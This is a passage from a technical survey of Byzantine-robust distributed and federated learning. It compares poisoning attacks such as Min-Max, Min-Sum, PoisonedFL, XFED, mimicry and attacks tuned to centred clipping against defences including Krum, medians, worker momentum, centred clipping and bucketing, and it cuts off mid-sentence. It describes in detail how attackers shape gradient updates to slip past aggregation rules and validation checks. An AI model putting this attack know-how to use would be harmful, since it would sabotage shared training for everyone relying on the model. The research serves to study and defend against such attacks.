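*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) puts the earlier attacks into a common form, in which the attackers send the average of the honest gradients plus γ times a fixed harmful direction. The paper tries three directions, which oppose the average gradient, its signs, and the vector of standard deviations. The best choice depends on the dataset. For each aggregation rule, the paper then searches for the largest γ that still works, whereas Fang and colleagues stopped at the first success.

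If the attackers don't know the server's rule, they can use one of two general limits on γ:

- Min-Max keeps the false vector's distance from every honest vector below the largest distance between any two honest vectors.
- Min-Sum adds up the false vector's squared distances to all honest vectors. It keeps this total below the largest total for any honest vector.

When honest noise is independent across many parameters, both limits allow a shift about as long as an honest worker's noise, which corresponds to z = 1. The formula in *A Little Is Enough* gives a smaller z when there are fewer attackers, such as z ≈ 0.47 for ten attackers out of 50.

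The following CIFAR-10 results for the AlexNet network use that number of attackers. The attackers know the honest gradients. Each attack column gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Fang and colleagues | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Attack tailored to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 21.8 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
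| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 12.6 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 | 36.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 12.3 | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 | 45.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 15.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Median | 65.5% | 12.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

The tailored attack reduces Krum's accuracy to 9.9%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Attackers who see only their own machines' gradients do almost as much damage, and their tailored attack still lowers the trimmed mean's accuracy by 45.0 points.

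With a small z, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* can help Krum. On a dataset of shopping records, it raised Krum's accuracy by about 16 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this to the regularising effect of small noise. Another likely reason is that the forged vector is close to the average of many gradients, so it is less noisy than the single honest gradient Krum would otherwise use.

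Fang and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the server tests each update on a small validation dataset. It computes the new model with and without the update, and rejects those that do the most harm. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defeated this defence by submitting several enormous vectors as updates. The underlying robust rule removes the enormous vectors whether or not one is left out, so the two models are almost identical and the test cannot identify the malicious update. The server then has to reject updates more or less at random. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, the attack reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing.

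Their own defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), is a form of spectral filtering. To save computation, the server finds the direction of largest variance in 10,000 randomly chosen parameters. It removes the workers whose gradients lie furthest out along that direction and averages the full gradients of the rest.

On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the most damaging attack lowered DnC's accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 36.8 for Multi-Krum, the best of the older rules. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed that attack against DnC themselves, which makes the result more convincing than a test with only old attacks.

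DnC failed when workers held different data. On FEMNIST, a collection of characters handwritten by 3,400 people, Min-Sum reduced DnC's accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3% when the attackers could see the honest gradients. When they could not, the largest drop from any attack was 12.7 points. Each writer's gradient points in a different direction, so the direction of largest variance may be unrelated to the attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues found that when data differ, attackers can do harm just by copying one honest worker.

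### Attackers who know less

Later attacks need less information and coordination. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that false updates can cancel out across rounds when attackers optimise each round separately. They ran Fang and colleagues' attack on MNIST against the trimmed mean. In about the last 1,500 rounds, over 40% of the entries in the false updates changed sign from one round to the next, and the final model was still accurate.

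Their attack, PoisonedFL, chooses a random sign for each parameter at the start and pushes in that direction until training ends. The attackers see only the models the server sends out. They test statistically whether the model has been moving in the chosen direction, and if it hasn't, they assume the server is filtering out their updates and send smaller ones. The paper reports that PoisonedFL broke eight defences, in many cases reducing the model to random guessing. It lists *A Little Is Enough* among the attacks that lack consistency between rounds, but that attack's shift also keeps the same signs throughout.

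PoisonedFL still requires the attackers to agree on a direction, whereas in XFED they never communicate. Each attacker trains honestly on its own data and then moves the resulting model in a harmful direction. It uses the changes in the server's model over past rounds to estimate how far it can safely move. In the stronger version, the harmful direction is the opposite of the attacker's own update. The paper defines this update as the full list of new parameters, so the attack shrinks the model towards zero. This would explain why the attackers agree on a direction without communicating, since they all start each round from the same model.

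On MNIST, averaging lost 81 points under this version, while the median, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lost 12 to 15. Four newer defences (SignGuard, FLAME, FreqFed and clipped clustering) were hardly better than no defence, losing 79 to 81 points. FLTrust, which compares updates with a gradient from a small trusted dataset on the server, lost 7. Mouri and colleagues object that such a dataset violates the principle that the server holds no client data. PoisonedFL did much less damage in these tests than in its own paper, with the trimmed mean losing 14 points and Multi-Krum 5, so rankings of attacks depend on the experimental setup.

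The older attacks are still dangerous when their strength is chosen well. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) uses both attacks from 2019, tuned to move the server's output as far as possible from the honest average. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained with ordinary gradient descent reached about 32% accuracy under reversed gradients and 25% under an adaptive attack. With Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises its updates, accuracy was about 83% and 74% under the same attacks. Accuracy also depended on worker momentum, a running average of past gradients that each worker sends in place of its latest one. With different momentum settings, ordinary gradient descent reached between 15% and 41% under the adaptive attack.

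None of these experiments rules out a stronger attack. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) avoids this problem for one simple method, in which workers send only the sign of each gradient entry and the server takes a majority vote. This leaves attackers so little freedom that the paper can identify an optimal attack and use it to bound the damage from any other.

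## Using past gradients: worker momentum and centred clipping

The small shift in *A Little Is Enough* succeeds because it points the same way in every round. Almost all the rules described so far use only the current round's vectors, so they cannot detect this pattern. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no such rule can fully stop this kind of attack. They also showed that median-like rules can fail even when every worker is honest. They proposed that workers send a running average of their gradients and that the server limit how far each vector can pull the new update away from the previous one.

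### Failing without an attacker

Suppose an odd number of honest workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true gradient is 0, and the average approaches it as the number of workers grows. The median and Krum always return +1 or −1, however many workers there are. The median can also differ from the mean when the distribution is skewed. If the values have density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, their mean is 1.5 but their median is about 1.26, and adding workers does not remove the difference.

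Karimireddy and colleagues formalised these examples by proving that there are simple convex problems with bounded noise on which ordinary distributed training converges, but the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum almost surely never reach the minimum. This holds for any number of workers, even if all of them are honest.

They also tested the rules on a long-tailed version of MNIST, in which each digit was half as common as the one before, so the two most common digits made up about 75% of the data. Sixteen honest workers each computed gradients on one image at a time. In a typical round, about twelve of the sixteen gradients came from the two common digits. Gradients for the same digit are close together, so the median-like rules treated the rest as outliers. Krum and both medians reached only 75% accuracy because the model learned only the two common digits.

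Centred clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem, but in this test both were probably close to plain averaging. Without attackers, the paper's trimmed mean discards nothing, and the default clipping radius of 100 is probably larger than most updates' distances from the centre. A batch size of one is also the worst case, since larger batches mix the digits. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that medians may be good enough for standard image recognition with large batches, but they are more worried about imbalanced data and language tasks.

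### Why a server without memory cannot win

The second theorem covers every algorithm whose output stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' names in each round. This includes Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean. For any such algorithm, there is a strongly convex problem on which the expected excess loss after t rounds is at least of order

δσ²/μ

where μ is the curvature of the loss. The theorem requires δn ≥ 4(1 + log t).

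The proof compares two situations that look the same to the server. Take 600 workers, of whom up to 60 may be Byzantine, and a model with one parameter x:

- In situation A, everyone is honest. A worker's gradient is usually x, but with probability 1/60 it is x − 7.75. The average gradient is x − 0.13, so the minimum is at 0.13.
- In situation B, every honest gradient is exactly x, so the minimum is at 0. The Byzantine workers send x − 7.75 as often as it would turn up in situation A.

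The server receives about ten odd values per round in both cases. If it ignores who sent them, it has to give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one. Records of who sent each value would soon distinguish the cases, because in A every worker sends an odd value now and then, while in B the odd values always come from the same group of at most 60 workers. With these numbers, the theorem's condition holds for more than a million rounds.

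Records of past gradients help only if attackers can't change identities. If a different set of workers can be Byzantine in each round, as Chen and colleagues allow, the lower bound also applies to algorithms with memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance.

Karimireddy and colleagues say in their abstract that attackers can eventually cause divergence, but this theorem proves only that attackers can cause an error that more training cannot remove. Larger batches reduce this error, but the practical damage can still be large. In slides about the paper, they report that the attack from *A Little Is Enough* lowered accuracy by 20 to 60% under every rule they tried. In the paper's version of this test, centred clipping without momentum also lost a lot of accuracy.

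### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, worker i starts from m = 0 and in each round sends

mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β)·gᵢ,ₜ + β·mᵢ,ₜ₋₁

instead of its latest gradient gᵢ,ₜ. The number β lies between 0 and 1. Recent gradients have the largest weights, and the result is roughly an average of the last 1/(1 − β) gradients.

The noise in honest workers' gradients is independent from round to round, so it partly cancels in this average. If the model moves slowly, the variance eventually falls by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β). A constant bias does not cancel. The table shows how this affects an attacker who keeps shifting a parameter by one standard deviation of the original noise.

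| β | Gradients averaged, roughly | Remaining honest noise | Attacker's shift, in units of remaining noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07 | 14 |

A shift that would pass as ordinary variation without momentum becomes an obvious outlier with it. A careful attacker can still avoid detection by measuring the spread of the momentum vectors and shrinking the shift to fit, but with β = 0.99 the shift can be only a fourteenth as large as it could be without momentum.

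Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum works with any aggregation rule whose expected squared error is at most cδρ², where c is a constant and ρ² is the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The average squared length of the gradient over T rounds is then of order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

which goes to zero as training continues. For a hundred workers, ten of them Byzantine, 1/n + δ is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so training takes about eleven times as many rounds as it would without attackers, constants aside. The disadvantage is that old gradients belong to old parameters. The proof deals with this by making the steps smaller as β approaches 1.

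The workers have to do the averaging. If the server averages its own outputs instead, the aggregation rule still receives vectors with the full noise, and any bias it lets through stays in the average. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had independently proposed worker momentum in the same study that checked Krum's noise condition in 400 training runs. According to *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022), El-Mhamdi and colleagues showed that momentum makes existing rules more robust when workers apply it, and argued that momentum at the server does not serve the same purpose. Karimireddy and colleagues added the convergence proof.

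In their own experiments, 25 workers trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Five were attackers, except in tests of the reversed-gradient attack from Xie and colleagues, where eleven were. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all tests.

### Centred clipping

The definition above requires a rule to return the exact average when δ = 0. Krum and the medians don't, so Karimireddy and colleagues designed a rule that does. Centred clipping starts from a reference point v, normally the previous round's output, and uses a radius τ:

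1. The server computes each worker's offset from the reference, mᵢ − v.
2. It shortens every offset longer than τ to length τ, without changing its direction.
3. It averages the offsets and adds the result to v.

It can repeat these steps from the new v, but one pass is the default.

In the earlier comparison of medians, the five honest workers sent (6, 5), (3, 2), (7, 0), (3, 4) and (1, 2), which average (4, 2.6), and the Byzantine worker sent (28, 11). If the previous output was (3, 2) and τ = 5, the honest offsets from that output are all shorter than 5, so the server leaves them unchanged. It shortens the Byzantine offset, (25, 9), from length 26.6 to 5, which gives (4.70, 1.69). The six offsets then average (1.62, 0.78), so the new output is (4.62, 2.78).

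A worker can move the output by at most τ/n, here 5/6, however long its vector is. The result still depends heavily on the radius:

| Radius τ | Output | Distance from honest average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.26, 2.27) | 0.81 |
| 5 | (4.62, 2.78) | 0.64 |
| 30 | (8, 4) | 4.24 |

With τ = 1, the server also shortens most of the honest offsets, and the output hardly moves from the old reference. With τ = 30, it shortens none of the offsets. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) describes how changing the radius moves the output between those of two older rules. A very large radius gives the average, and a very small one gives the geometric median if the server repeats the steps until the output settles.

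The server's computation grows linearly with the number of workers n, whereas Krum's grows with n². Karimireddy and colleagues also say the rule is compatible with secure aggregation, though the server would presumably have to trust the devices to clip their own vectors, much as the server in RFA trusts them to compute their own weights.

For δ ≤ 0.1, they prove that after l passes the output v satisfies

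E‖v − x̄‖² ≤ 3·(9.7δ)ˡ · E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000·δρ²

where x̄ is the honest average and v₀ is the starting point. The proof uses a slightly different procedure, with separate groups of workers for the early passes and the last one. No rule can achieve an error of smaller order than δρ², so centred clipping is optimal up to the constant.

However, the constant c = 4000 is very large. With 10% attackers, the last term is 400ρ², while a server that picked one honest vector at random would have an expected squared error below ρ². Under the convergence theorem for momentum, a hundred workers, ten of them attackers, may need about 400 times as many rounds as one honest worker alone. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and the rule does far better in experiments.

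### Choosing the radius

In theory, the server should use

τ² = 4(1 − δ)·(4ρ² + 4B²/3) / (√3·δ)

where B² bounds the expected squared error of the reference point. For δ = 0.1 and B = ρ, the radius is about 10.5ρ, so the server would rarely clip an honest vector. But it would have to know ρ, which it can't measure without knowing who is honest.

Karimireddy and colleagues report that the choice of clipping radius makes little difference, because accuracy was stable at radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000 without momentum. But a radius of 1,000 would hardly clip any gradient of ordinary size, so the good result at that radius probably means that the attacks barely harmed plain averaging.

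Later work found the radius much harder to choose. Özfatura and colleagues saw training diverge more often with radii of 10 or above. Centred clipping failed even without attackers when the radius was 0.1, momentum was strong and each worker had different data.

The clipping radius is also hard to choose in networks without a server, where each machine clips what it receives around its own parameters. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023) points out that nobody can compute the ideal radius in practice, because it depends on which users are honest. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) sets the radius from the distances to a machine's closest neighbours, which worked well against all three attacks it tested. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) argues that this rule of thumb lacks theoretical support, and derives a radius that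 machines can compute and that theory supports.

The server can also clip gradients before applying another aggregation rule. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, found that a fixed threshold helps against some attacks but makes others more harmful. They propose a threshold that adapts to the received vectors.

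### Attacking from the reference point

Attackers can work out the reference point for centred clipping, which is the server's previous output. The server broadcasts the model after every round, so anyone who knows the step size can divide the last change in the model by it to recover that output. Older attacks start from the current honest average, which may be far from the reference, and clipping then shortens the harmful part along with the rest. Özfatura and colleagues instead start from the reference and add a harmful vector of length 1, roughly perpendicular to the reference. With τ = 1, the server doesn't clip this vector.

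Momentum makes the attack stronger. The reference changes slowly from round to round, so the perpendicular direction does too, and the errors add up. To show how much this accumulation matters, Özfatura and colleagues reversed the sign of the attack from *A Little Is Enough* in every other round. The original attack defeats the trimmed mean, but with the sign reversals, training converged normally.

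Checking the angle to the reference would not expose the attackers either. With τ = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the attack vector had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the reference, while the honest average had only 0.2. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle.)

With five attackers among 25 workers and identically distributed data, the attack reduced accuracy under centred clipping by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and by 40% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Both results are for β = 0.99, the setting that had worked best against older attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by only 5 to 7%.

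Özfatura and colleagues' own defence makes the reference harder to predict. The server sorts the workers by their similarity to the reference and forms small groups that each mix similar and dissimilar workers. It then clips one group's average at a time and updates the reference after each group. With β = 0.9, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to accuracy without attackers. The paper calls this "complete robustness" against its attack, but that claim is too strong because the first group still uses the predictable reference and the experiments don't include an attack designed for the new defence.

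### Filters that keep records

A server can also use past gradients to identify attackers and exclude them. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) did this two years before the lower bound for rules without memory. The server keeps a running average of each worker's gradients. After k rounds, an honest worker's average should be within about 1/√k of the average true gradient, so the server permanently removes workers whose averages are further away. A second running average measures how each worker's gradients align with the model's movement from its starting point, which limits the harm from attackers who pass the first check.

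For convex losses, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the lowest loss is of order

1/ε + 1/(ε²n) + δ²/ε²

up to logarithmic factors. Alistarh and colleagues prove that the last two terms are unavoidable. With a hundred workers and ten attackers, those terms are equal, so the attackers only about double the training time.

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to neural networks. Its method, SafeguardSGD, adds up each worker's gradients over a short and a long window. The server finds a worker whose sum is close to those of more than half the workers, removes any worker whose sum is too far from that one, and averages the current gradients of the rest. This works because the noise in an honest worker's sum over T rounds grows like √T, while a steady bias grows like T. A bias one tenth the size of the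 noise in a single round takes about a hundred rounds to match the noise in the sum.

SafeguardSGD's bound also contains δ² where the bound for worker momentum has δ, which means twice as many rounds in the same example instead of eleven times as many. This better bound depends on a stronger assumption, that an honest gradient is never more than a fixed distance from its expected value. The assumption matters because if honest workers occasionally send large values, as in situation A above, attackers can imitate them.

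Karimireddy and colleagues raise two practical objections to SafeguardSGD. Removing a worker for good is risky if the suspicion is wrong, and the thresholds were set differently for different attacks. They also found that the published algorithm removes a worker only after using its gradient, so each attacker can send one enormous vector. In a test with four attackers among ten workers, such vectors ruined the model, while centred clipping withstood them easily. Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention an easy fix in a footnote: the server can also check for vectors far from the majority.

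### Variance reduction

Momentum with a fixed β reduces the noise in honest workers' gradients but doesn't eliminate it, whereas variance reduction can if each worker has a fixed, finite dataset. In SAGA, a variance reduction method, a worker stores the last gradient it computed for each training example. When it draws an example, it computes a new gradient, subtracts the stored one and adds the average of all stored gradients. As the model converges, the new and stored gradients become almost equal and the noise disappears. Byrd-SAGA (2020) aggregates these corrected gradients with a geometric median. Storing the gradients can take a lot of memory. With 10,000 examples and a million parameters, a worker would have to store ten billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at single precision.

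Byz-VR-MARINA (2023) avoids that storage. In most rounds, each worker computes gradients on the same batch at the old and new parameters, and adds the change to its previous gradient estimate. Errors build up, so in randomly chosen rounds the workers replace their estimates with gradients computed on all their data. Li, Liu and Yi (2026) list these full gradients and the uncompressed messages sent with them as the method's main drawbacks in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*.

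Karimireddy and colleagues combined the two ideas in a version of momentum that adds the same kind of correction. Over T rounds, the average squared gradient falls like T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2), so making it a hundred times smaller takes about a thousand times as many rounds instead of ten thousand. Each worker must compute two gradients per round, and the proof needs a stronger smoothness assumption.

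None of these methods removes the differences between workers' datasets. In Li and colleagues' comparison, every method has a final error that grows with ζ².

Using only some of the workers in each round creates another difficulty. If 20 of 100 workers are Byzantine and the server picks ten at random, attackers will be the majority in about four of every thousand rounds. Rules that need an honest majority cannot help in those rounds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) adapts Byz-VR-MARINA to this setting by clipping the gradient differences, which limits how far the model can move when attackers are the majority.

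### Sending less: double momentum

Sending a million numbers in every round is slow, so workers often send only the largest entries. To avoid permanently losing the rest, the worker and the server both keep a copy of the worker's last estimate. The worker sends the largest entries of the difference between its current momentum and that copy, and both use them to update their copies. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) combined this scheme with ordinary worker momentum and a robust aggregation rule.

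Li and colleagues apply momentum twice. Each worker keeps a running average of its gradients, then a running average of that average, and sends changes in the second. They prove that this roughly halves the variance when the newest gradient has a small weight. Halving that weight in ordinary momentum would do the same, with the same average delay. A more convincing advantage is that the doubly averaged vector changes less between rounds, so the worker leaves out less when it sends only part of the change.

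Their method needs no large batches or full gradients. A variant with variance reduction reduces the gradient's length to ε in about 1/ε³ rounds instead of 1/ε⁴. The theoretical improvement over the 2024 method is less clear, because Li and colleagues claim it only for the non-asymptotic regime, and the older method has the better bound in their own comparison when ε is very small.

### Training without waiting

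All these methods wait for every worker in each round, so a round lasts until the slowest worker finishes. In asynchronous training, the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives and sends the new model back to the worker that sent it. The server then has no complete set of vectors to compare, and a Byzantine worker can flood it with messages. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) write in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* that earlier theory avoided the problem by assuming a known limit on delays or on the share of Byzantine messages.

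The Throttle algorithm gives a worker's first message in a round the weight 1/n and later messages the weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on. The round ends when every worker has sent something, and all workers then restart from the same model. However many messages a worker sends, their total weight stays below 1/n + 1/(q − 1). With a hundred workers and q = 101, sending extra messages can at most double a worker's influence. A smaller q makes better use of fast workers but lets attackers gain more influence by sending many messages.

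Centred clipping suits this scheme because the server can clip each vector on arrival, using only the reference and the radius, whereas Krum would need all the vectors at once. Throttle's guarantee includes an error that more training does not remove, as expected for a method without momentum. Otsuka and colleagues note that in synchronous training, momentum or variance reduction can remove the part of this error caused by gradient noise. In their experiments, Throttle was faster and more robust than the other methods they tested, and it beat ordinary asynchronous training even without attackers.

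The algorithm as published seems vulnerable to a worker that sends nothing. The round then never ends, and the weights of the other workers' messages shrink towards zero until training stops. This doesn't show up in the convergence theorem, where each step counts in proportion to its weight. A deadline for each round would fix the problem, but the server would have to decide how long to wait for slow honest workers.

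## Resampling and bucketing when workers hold different data

Worker momentum averages out the noise in a worker's gradients, but not the differences caused by that worker's data. Suppose one phone's owner writes in Welsh and all the others write in English. The Welsh writer's phone produces a gradient that differs from the rest in every round, and a longer running average only makes the difference clearer, so a rule that discards outliers will discard that phone's gradient.

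*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Resampling* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, June 2020) showed that robust rules can spoil training when workers hold different data, even if every worker is honest. It proposed averaging the workers' vectors in small random groups before applying a robust rule. A later version simplified the grouping and replaced "Resampling" in the title with "Bucketing".

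### Thirteen workers against twelve

Suppose 25 honest workers train a model with one parameter, and because their data differ, 13 send +1 and 12 send −1. The average is 0.04, but the median is +1. Krum with f = 5 scores each worker by adding up the squared distances to the 18 nearest values sent by other workers. Each worker that sends +1 scores 24 and each that sends −1 scores 28. Krum picks the lowest score, so it also returns +1.

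The earlier example of median-like rules failing without an attacker used the same values, but each worker's sign was random and changed from round to round, so larger batches would have helped. Here the same thirteen workers determine the result in every round, and the model never learns from the other twelve.

He and colleagues tested this on the unbalanced version of MNIST described earlier. They sorted the images by digit and divided them equally, in order, among 24 honest workers, so about twelve workers had only the most common digit and six had only the second most common. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. The test images had the same imbalance, so a model that recognises only the two most common digits scores about 75%, and one that recognises the top three scores about 87%. The models trained with either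 median had therefore learned to recognise little beyond the two most common digits.

### The mimic attack

Attackers can make this imbalance worse without sending anything that looks false. In the mimic attack, all Byzantine workers copy the vector of one honest worker. No check on a single vector can expose them, because an honest worker sent the same vector. Adding a little noise to each copy would also defeat a search for exact duplicates.

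Suppose five of 25 workers are mimics that copy the same honest worker, and all honest vectors are equally far apart, with squared distance ρ². Krum again adds up 18 distances. The copied worker and its five copies each have five neighbours at distance zero, so they each score 13ρ², while every other worker scores 18ρ². Krum therefore picks the copied vector, and the model trains on one worker's data. Averaging is affected much less, because the copied worker's weight rises from 1/20 without the mimics to 6/25, and all the other workers still count.

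To do the most harm, the attackers watch the honest workers for about one pass through the data and find the direction in which their vectors vary most. They then copy the worker whose vectors lie furthest out in that direction.

The 2020 version of the paper also includes a simpler variant with eight honest workers, half with one dataset and half with another. When the attackers copied one half, accuracy under both medians fell to around 50%.

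### Averaging in random groups

In the original resampling procedure, the server makes n new vectors, each the average of s received vectors drawn at random, and uses no received vector more than s times. It then applies Krum or another rule to the new vectors. Bucketing is simpler:

1. The server shuffles the n received vectors.
2. It splits them into buckets of s vectors (the last bucket may be smaller) and averages each bucket.
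3. It applies the robust rule to the averages.

In He and colleagues' comparison, training converged almost equally fast with resampling and bucketing. They prefer bucketing because it leaves fewer vectors to aggregate. With 25 workers and s = 2, Krum compares 78 pairs of vectors after bucketing and 300 after resampling.

For example, suppose ten honest workers send +1, ten send −1, and five mimics send +1. The honest average is 0, but the median of the 25 values is always +1. With buckets of two, many buckets contain one value of each sign and average 0. The median of the 13 bucket averages is 0 in about 98% of rounds and +1 in the rest.

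Attackers who send very large positive values do better than mimics here, because every bucket they land in counts as positive, but they still can't push the median above +1.

### What a bucket costs

Averaging s honest vectors reduces the expected squared distance between two of them from ρ² to ρ²/s. The disadvantage is that one attacker can spoil a whole bucket. There are about n/s buckets and f attackers can spoil up to f of them, so the Byzantine fraction can rise from δ to sδ. If the rule tolerates a fraction δₘₐₓ, the server can set s no higher than δₘₐₓ/δ. For 25 workers and five attackers, this leaves little choice:

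| Bucket size s | Buckets | Buckets attackers can spoil | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 13 | 5 | 38% |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 56% |

With buckets of three, the attackers would corrupt a majority of buckets in about 36% of rounds. Buckets of two give 13 vectors, which is just enough for Krum, since it needs more than 2f + 2 = 12. Bulyan needs 4f + 3 = 23, so with 13 vectors it can tolerate only two attackers.

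*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (July 2026) argues that steps like bucketing can lower the breakdown point, as the table illustrates, and that they add computation. The objection about computation hardly applies to Krum, which has far fewer distances to compute with bucketing.

In 2017, Chen and colleagues had already averaged workers' gradients in groups before taking a geometric median, and they faced the same trade-off. But they kept the groups fixed and aimed to reduce noise among workers with the same kind of data. When workers hold different data, the averages of fixed groups differ in the same way every round. Reshuffling the workers each round changes which ones are averaged together, so no worker is permanently in the minority.

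Critics of bucketing also focus mainly on the shuffle. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, compare bucketing to the median of means and argue that random grouping reduces the spread of the honest vectors only on average, which makes the worst case much worse. They instead average each vector with its nearest neighbours. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), this method takes more computation than bucketing but improves robustness more.

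### Accuracy before and after

The table shows test accuracy with s = 2. The first two result columns are for the unbalanced test without attackers. The last two are for a test with five mimics and 20 honest workers, where each honest worker has images of mostly one digit.

| Rule | No attackers | With bucketing | Mimic attack | With bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37% | 53% |
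| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | about 64% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 79% | 91% |

Even with bucketing, Krum is the least accurate of the three in both tests, probably because it still selects a single bucket, so each round's update uses input from at most two workers.

Plain averaging, which bucketing hardly changes, reached 98.7% in the first test and 92.7% in the second, more than any rule in the table. So in these two tests, bucketing mostly recovers accuracy that the robust rules themselves lose. Centred clipping with bucketing matched averaging in both.

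Other attacks better test whether the combination protects a model. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, He and colleagues also tried reversed gradients, flipped labels, and the two attacks of 2019 described earlier. Bucketing improved almost every rule under almost every attack, and worker momentum alone was not enough. In a separate test with flipped labels, Krum without bucketing selected a Byzantine worker in nearly every round, probably because the Byzantine workers drew on the whole dataset and so their gradients resembled one another more than the honest workers' gradients did.

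None of these attacks targeted bucketing, however, and Allouah and colleagues report that bucketing failed against strong attacks in their own experiments.

The theory covers only some of these results. He and colleagues prove that, with suitable buckets, the expected squared error of Krum and the geometric median is at most cδρ², as the convergence theorem for momentum requires. For Krum, the proof requires attackers to spoil fewer than a quarter of the buckets, but in the experiments they could spoil 38%. The geometric median tolerates any fraction of spoiled buckets below half. For Krum, c is at least 85, which is still large, though much less than the 4,000 for centred clipping.

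### The strange worker and the attacker

With momentum and bucketing, the average squared gradient stops falling at a level of order δζ². Lie He and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general.

Take ten workers and a model with one parameter x. Nine workers have the gradient x, and the tenth has x − 10. There are two possibilities:

- The tenth worker is honest and has unusual data. The average gradient is x − 1, so the best model is x = 1.
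- The tenth worker is Byzantine. The average honest gradient is x, so the best model is x = 0.

The server receives the same ten vectors in both cases, so it ends up with the same model, which must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two answers. In the general version of the proof, the squared gradient is at least δζ²/4 in one of the cases.

Su and Vaidya had used the same ambiguity in 2015 to show that agents can't always find the exact minimum. The newer result quantifies the error. In the lower bound for rules without memory, past gradients exposed the attackers, but here the tenth worker behaves identically in both cases in every round, so neither records nor larger batches can help. Ignoring the Welsh phone leaves its owner with a poor model, but using its gradients lets an attacker pose as a Welsh user.

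He and colleagues call this "a very strong negative result" that seems to make robustness impossible in real federated learning.

### One model that fits everyone

The proof depends on the honest workers wanting different models. A large enough network may be able to fit English and Welsh at once, in which case there is a setting of the parameters at which every honest worker's gradient is zero. He and colleagues express this with a different limit on heterogeneity:

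average of ‖∇Qᵢ − ∇Q‖² over the honest workers ≤ B²·‖∇Q‖²

The workers' gradients may differ while the overall gradient is large, but the differences must shrink as it does. An attacker who keeps pulling in another direction therefore becomes easier to notice towards the end of training. If this condition holds and B² is below 1/(60cδ), the error goes to zero at the same rate as for workers with identical data. The server needs an aggregation rule whose error shrinks automatically as the honest workers' vectors come together, which centred clipping with a fixed radius doesn't guarantee.

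The condition is strict. With c = 85 and 10% attackers, B² must be below 0.002, so a typical worker's gradient can differ from the average by at most about 4% of the average's length. Workers who each hold a single digit are very unlikely to come that close. According to the paper, one can always choose a smaller B² by allowing a positive ζ², but then the error of order δζ² returns.

The experiments support at least the direction of the argument. With 20 workers, three of them Byzantine, widening the network's layers reduced the measured B², and the training loss fell faster.

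### Steep losses and flat ones

A uniform limit ζ² has a problem of its own, which is that many simple tasks don't satisfy it. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning: Tight Error Bounds and Breakdown Point under Data Heterogeneity*, give an example from least-squares regression. Two honest workers fit a single parameter θ. The first worker's gradient is θ, and the second has data that carry no information about θ, so its gradient is always 0. The gap between them grows with θ, and no finite ζ² covers every θ. The paper therefore allows both kinds of disagreement:

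average of ‖∇Qᵢ − ∇Q‖² over the honest workers ≤ G² + B²·‖∇Q‖²

The two workers satisfy this condition with G = 0 and B = 1. Setting B = 0 gives the older condition, with G in place of ζ.

Under this model, no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error unless

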